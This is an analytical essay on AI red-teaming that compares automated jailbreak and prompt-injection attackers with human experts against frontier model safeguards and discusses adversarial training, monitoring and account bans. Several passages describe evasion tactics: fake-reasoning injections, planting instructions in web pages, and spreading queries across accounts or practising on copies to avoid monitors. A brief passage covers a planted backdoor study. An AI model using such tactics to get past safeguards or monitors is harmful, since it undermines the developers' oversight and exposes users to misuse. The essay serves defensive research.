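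A second human advantage is the ability to apply lessons from one task to another. Someone who discovers that a model trusts fake error messages will try them on the next forbidden request. The four attack methods in the capability study start each request from scratch, so Panfilov and colleagues accept that these methods don't capture what such "lifelong learners" can do. AutoDAN-Turbo stores strategies to reuse on later requests, but in a comparison they cite, it did worse than TAP, which has no such memory. GPT-Red did carry lessons over to new tasks, so this ability looks easier to automate than creativity.

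Unreliable scoring is a bigger problem for some attackers than for others. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the model that judged their attempts. Better judges were more likely to pick a working prompt when only one attempt counted. When all 25 counted, success was almost the same with any judge, so the judge had little effect on the quality of the attackers' prompts. A developer can therefore make up for a weak judge in a short attack by checking every attempt afterwards.

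That solution works less well in a search of 660,000 queries or a long training run, because the program uses each score to decide what to try next, so errors build up. An expert can read an answer and notice that it is nonsense or leaves out the one step that matters. This advantage should last longest for requests where even a capable judge model can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one.

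Good attacker models tend to refuse, which gives people a much weaker advantage. Modest fine-tuning removes refusals from open-weight models, so the problem mainly affects outside testers who want to use the best closed models. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, so an outside tester may have to attack the newest model with a less capable one. This disadvantage is temporary for any given target.

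### Experts can use automated attackers too

The forecast treats human ability as fixed, even though experts already work with programs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's red team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The chatbot eventually gave them a recipe. The testers supplied the algorithm and chose the target, but no person could have made that many attempts by hand.

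An expert who uses an automated attacker can do anything it does alone, so better automated attackers also make experts better. Automated attackers could catch up with experts who work by hand, but a developer might still find many more weaknesses by hiring experts to use them than by running them alone. They can replace experts only when expert help adds almost nothing.

The leaderboard gives some indication of how much human expertise helped in July 2026. FAR.AI's main figures assume a low-effort attacker who only runs the toolkit. On some models, an expert who could learn from the successful attacks and refine them found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The announcement does not identify those models, which matters because finding ten times as many jailbreaks on a weak model like Grok 4.5 is less significant than finding the first one on a strong model.

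On GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's program found no universal jailbreak after the launch, while UK AISI's experts had found some in every round before it. They attacked different versions, since OpenAI had blocked the attacks that UK AISI reported. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the fixes probably left at least one for the program to find.

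FAR.AI's program was also far from the best automated attacker available. It combined popular, mostly known techniques, and OpenAI had already used much more intensive automated red-teaming to strengthen GPT-5.6's safeguards. OpenAI says this work found universal jailbreaks and improved the safeguards' coverage of them. The experts still found other universal jailbreaks. Either OpenAI's automated red-teaming missed these weaknesses or the fixes for the weaknesses it found were too narrow, and the public accounts don't show which.

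## Will defenses adapt to automated attackers?

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks with automated attackers and fixed the ones it found, yet UK AISI's experts kept finding others. This pattern may become common, because a developer that uses automated attackers to improve its defenses will mainly remove the weaknesses those attackers can find. The argument has five steps:

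1. A developer can run an automated attacker on its own model far more often than it could pay people to attack it.
2. It trains the model, or the classifiers around it, on the attacks that succeed.
3. The released model then resists that attacker, and probably similar ones that outsiders build.
4. People attack differently, so the training removes fewer of the weaknesses they would find.
5. An automated attacker that matched experts on the old model therefore falls behind them on the new one.

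If this is right, automated attackers could keep matching experts on old models but never match them on new ones. In December 2025, OpenAI described the first three steps as its plan for protecting a browser agent. An automated attacker would find exploits so that the company could patch them before criminals used them.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Training on automated attacks might teach a model a general skill, such as ignoring any instruction that comes from a web page, and then human attacks would fail too. Or it might teach the model to recognize a long list of tricks, and human attackers would only need a trick that isn't on the list.

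### How OpenAI hardened its models

Wallace and colleagues have used attacks from GPT-Red or its weaker precursors to train every production model since GPT-5.3, or since GPT-5.2 according to their longer paper. For GPT-5.6, the team ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing.

GPT-5.6 Sol resists GPT-Red's attacks well. GPT-Red's fake-reasoning attacks, in which planted text imitates the model's private notes, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

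OpenAI's models also got steadily better at resisting a fixed set of known attacks on agents that search the web and call other software. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 resisted 42% of these attacks, GPT-5.2 57%, GPT-5.4 70% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91%.

A model can also become more robust by refusing more or doing less. Wallace and colleagues tested for this and report that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer. But the models differ in many other ways, so the trend alone can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues also ran a smaller controlled experiment, which is better evidence. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The third kind produced the most robust defenders, and did so fastest.

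The attacker's success rate fell sharply several times during these runs, as the defender learned to resist its latest strategy. But later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was improving overall rather than just forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones.

GPT-Red could also break OpenAI's released models from before GPT-5.6, even though the company had trained them on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. So hardening a model against one attacker didn't protect it from a stronger one of the same type. This is a problem for the third step of the argument, although outsiders would have to build such an attacker themselves.

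### Why resisting one attacker doesn't mean resisting others

Suppose we sort attacks into kinds. Attacker A uses kind i with probability A(i), and attacks of that kind succeed with probability s(i). Its success rate per attempt is the sum

A(1) × s(1) + A(2) × s(2) + …

Training on A's attacks reduces this sum. A kind of attack that A rarely uses adds little to the sum, so training can leave the model almost as vulnerable to that kind of attack as before.

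Now suppose attacker B faces the same model but prefers other kinds of attack. If B uses no kind more than c times as often as A does, then

B's success rate ≤ c × A's success rate.

If attacker B is at most 100 times as likely as attacker A to try any given attack, and A succeeds 0.05% of the time, B can succeed at most 5% of the time. But if B uses even one kind of attack that A never tries, as people who invent new kinds of attack do, no multiple is large enough, and A's failure guarantees nothing about B.

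The effect of safety training can be narrow. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger was enough to remove the backdoor, but safety training without the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. This is an extreme case, because a planted backdoor is probably more isolated from the rest of a model's behavior than a natural weakness is.

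### How the hardened models did against other attackers

The table shows how often several kinds of attack succeeded in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Indirect injections are planted in material that an agent reads.

| Attacks | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | Per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
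| Indirect injections from Gray Swan's contests | Within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Machine-written jailbreaks, cybersecurity | Per prompt | 41.0% | 8.5% |
| Machine-written jailbreaks, high-risk biology | Per prompt | 94.2% | 2.7% |

The success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections fell 18-fold from one model to the next, while that of the contest attacks fell only about threefold (or about 3.5-fold per attempt, if attempts were independent). OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so we would expect this gap if training against an attacker helps most against that attacker. The comparison is rough, because the scenarios differed and Gray Swan had selected its 1,810 attacks from two contests earlier in 2026. But a threefold reduction is still large, so Astra did not just learn to recognize GPT-Red's attacks.

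Older human attacks did even worse. When Wallace and colleagues reran attacks from the 2025 public competition on GPT-5.6, none succeeded, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. This is good evidence that automated training can remove weaknesses people had already found, but much weaker evidence about what people could find now, because the contestants had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6. In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, defenses that stopped most fixed attacks often failed against a program that adapted its attacks.

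GPT-5.6 also did less well on the harder tests that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks, unfamiliar sets of tasks, and the whole field of agentic coding. It resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Its failure rate was therefore at least 11% on each test, far above 0.05%, though some of the failures may be grading errors.

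Training against prompt injections did little to improve resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its classifiers, resisted long jailbreak conversations about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, so GPT-5.6 presumably had less practice against them. The table's 94.2% for biology exaggerates the weakness, because those prompts came from attackers that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Deployed products also have classifiers.

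GPT-6 Astra did far better on the same jailbreaks after OpenAI changed its robustness training. Half the prompts came from an attacker that hadn't supplied any of the training data. OpenAI gives only combined results, but Astra resisted 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks overall, so it must have resisted at least 83% of those from this attacker, even if it resisted all the others. Its resistance therefore carried over from one automated attacker to another, though both sets of prompts were fixed and OpenAI chose both attackers.

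### Did people keep their advantage?

The best evidence that defenses have adapted to automated attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (measured in A100 chips) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model at first solved 10.0%. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, it solved none.

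That 0% applies only to this attack, and UK AISI broke the safeguards in every round of testing. However, its experts had the unusual advantage of being able to read the exact policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI has not said how much of this information its automated attackers received for GPT-5.6, so better access, as well as human skill, may have contributed to UK AISI's success. UK AISI's red team also uses its own programs.

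The results for GPT-6 Astra are more encouraging for the defense. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming companies access to a testing version that showed which layer had blocked each attempt. The companies used experts and automated methods, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then worked to block those jailbreaks. If the companies put in a serious effort, people had no obvious advantage here. But OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the companies worked, and they had to find attacks that covered a range of forbidden tasks and left the model capable.

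Claude models have also improved against some types of attack while stalling or getting worse against others. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. In the system card for the next version, 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Franco's automated jailbreaks also worked more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

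People still had some success attacking newer OpenAI models in live contests, such as Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, which included GPT-6.1 Terra. Nobody has published GPT-Red's success rate on the same scenarios, so we can't tell whether hardening the models reduced its success more than people's.

### Can self-play cover more of what people would try?

A developer could try to close the gap by making its automated attacker more varied. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single language model both to write attacks and to respond to them as the defender.

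In theory, such a game could produce a perfectly safe defender. If training reaches an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy. So if the defender can always give a safe answer, no attack can succeed at the equilibrium, because the defender would do better by switching to the safe answer. But real training only tests the attacks that the attacker produces, so both sides can stop improving while there are still successful attacks that the attacker hasn't found.

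Self-play made the attacks more varied in this study. Liu and colleagues gave 1,000 starting prompts to an attacker trained by self-play and to one trained on its own. The attacker trained on its own gradually converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the starting prompts had little in common. The self-play attacker continued to cover many subjects. However, the comparison measured similarity in meaning, which may reflect the subject of a request more than the trick used to get an answer, and a defender also needs practice against many different tricks.

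GPT-Red's attacks were varied because it trained against many defenders at once. In one early run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

Even so, all the defenders came from one company, and their mistakes shaped what the attacker learned to look for. In the smaller AdvGRPO study, where the attacks became too similar, the defender improved much less against human-written jailbreaks than on a standard set of requests. This fits the fourth step of the argument well, though the attacker was far weaker than GPT-Red.

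### Does extra compute help attackers or defenders more?

A developer that keeps training against new attacks may still lose ground if attackers need less computing power to improve. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe and colleagues varied the computing power used for attacks and for adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks made against it. Attacks gained more from extra computing power than adversarial training did.

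In a simple model, multiplying attack compute by ten raises the log-odds of a successful attack by a, and multiplying defense compute by ten lowers them by d. To cancel a tenfold increase in attack compute, the defender must multiply its own by 10^(a/d). If a is twice d, the defender needs 100 times as much compute as before.

Canale reanalyzed the data in October 2026 and reached a more hopeful result about larger models. The compute that adversarial training needs to bring attack success below 10% grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the model's number of parameters. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 6 times. The compute needed for the original training grows faster than that, so adversarial training would take up a shrinking share of the developer's budget.

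These results are compatible because Canale keeps the target fixed as the model grows, while Howe and colleagues also let the attacker use more compute. A developer could need relatively little compute to protect a bigger model against today's attacks and still fall behind an attacker who keeps adding more. Both results come from Pythia models that classify text, which are much smaller and simpler than commercial chatbots, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. The training procedure also varied with model size.

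Defenders can also spend compute while the model is answering. A 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, cited by Howe and colleagues, suggests that giving a model more time to reason can reliably improve its robustness. A developer spends this compute on every request, including harmless ones, but spends training compute only once. The benefit can also be small, as it was when Dziemian and colleagues replayed injections on Kimi K2.

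*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness by the compute an attacker needs, because two models that both eventually fail may take vastly different amounts to break. It finds that larger models resist some types of attack better, but that the benefit varies by attack type. Like Howe and colleagues, it concludes that size alone doesn't reliably improve robustness.

The developer's main advantage is that it can usually spend much more than an attacker. If an A100 costs $1 an hour to rent, the searches for GPT-5.6 cost about $700,000, compared with the $330 in queries that Boundary Point Jailbreaking used against Anthropic's classifiers. A fix also protects the model from everyone who would have used the same attack. But an attacker can succeed by finding a single serious weakness that the developer missed.

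### Catching attackers by their behavior

A developer can also make automated attacks harder without fixing the underlying weakness, by watching for accounts that send many similar messages and often trigger the classifiers.

OpenAI reviews accounts whose activity crosses set thresholds for biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk. Depending on what the review finds, it can monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, remove access to some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can label each user's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

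These measures can work even if the monitors miss many attempts. In a deliberately difficult test, GPT-5.6's monitors caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity activity. If each attempt independently has a 19.4% chance of escaping detection, the chance that five in a row escape is about 0.03%. A jailbreak that reliably evades the monitors would remove this protection, so the monitors are most useful while an attacker is still searching for one.

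Account bans could add much more to the cost of an automated attack than a human one. Suppose half of an attacker's queries trigger a classifier, the developer bans an account after 100 of these, and a new account costs $20. The 660,000 queries behind the Boundary Point attack would use up 3,300 accounts and cost $66,000, or 200 times the original $330. A contestant who held 900 chats would need five accounts, for $100. The real thresholds are secret, but any similar policy would add far more to the cost of the automated attack.

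Account bans do much less against prompt injections. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page doesn't need an account during the attack, because the text reaches the model through the victim's account. The attacker may use an account to practice, but monitors for dangerous subjects wouldn't flag practice on a harmless goal, such as getting an agent to add a limerick to a summary.

Account monitoring and bans don't limit a developer's own automated attacker. This could leave outside programs less effective than experts in practice, even if similar programs match experts in the developer's tests. Monitoring doesn't show whether the developer's automated tests have missed anything.

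### The cost of a wider safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups to decide which ones Fable 5's classifiers should block. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses that can also be legitimate, such as developing exploits. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, and does not aim to block ordinary debugging.

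Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests and some harmless ones, which it calls the safety margin. A request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (harmful) and blocks everything above 60. A request for malware normally scores 80, but an attacker can disguise it so that it scores 45 and gets through. Lowering the threshold to 40 would block the attack, but it would also block a programmer's innocent question that scores 42. An attacker that improves its disguise a little at a time will need more attempts to get below 40, and more of those attempts will trigger the classifier.

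The margin is less helpful against an attack that lowers the score sharply. It also affects both human and automated attackers, so it won't necessarily change which is more successful. Its main advantage is that a developer can widen it without knowing what the next attack will look like.

OpenAI has made a similar tradeoff with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but OpenAI acknowledges that they also hinder some legitimate users. It lets users retry their prompts on less capable models.

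OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that look high-risk. An automated attacker that triggers many warnings could then face a stricter model partway through its search, while most users would see no change. Security researchers are an exception, because their legitimate work can look like an attack. For this reason, OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool and offers verified researchers a version with fewer restrictions.

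### How attackers could adapt in turn

Attackers can respond to monitoring by sending fewer queries to the target. Jailbreak-Zero already does this by filtering its prompts on small models first. Training the attacker can also reduce queries, because an attacker that has learned what usually works needs less trial and error.

Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts so that no single account crosses a threshold. Developers can look for accounts with the same payment details or nearly identical messages, but attackers can vary these with some extra money or effort. Bans are also much less effective once a search succeeds. If the attack it finds is universal, the result can be worth losing thousands of accounts, and other people can use it from accounts with clean records.

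The third option is to practice on a copy, as GPT-Red did with an unusually good simulation of the office vending machine. Outsiders can run open-weight models privately, but they can't download Anthropic's classifiers or the probes that read Claude's internal activity. OpenAI trains separate probes for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra because the models' internal activity differs, so practicing on even an accurate copy of one system might not help much against the other. Many of GPT-Red's attacks failed to transfer between OpenAI's models, which suggests that attacks that work on an outsider's imitation would often fail against the real system.

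All three responses require skill or money, so a well-funded group is more likely to manage them than someone running a public toolkit. They also change what an automated attack looks like. A program that did its searching elsewhere and sent ten well-chosen messages would be about as hard to spot as a human expert.
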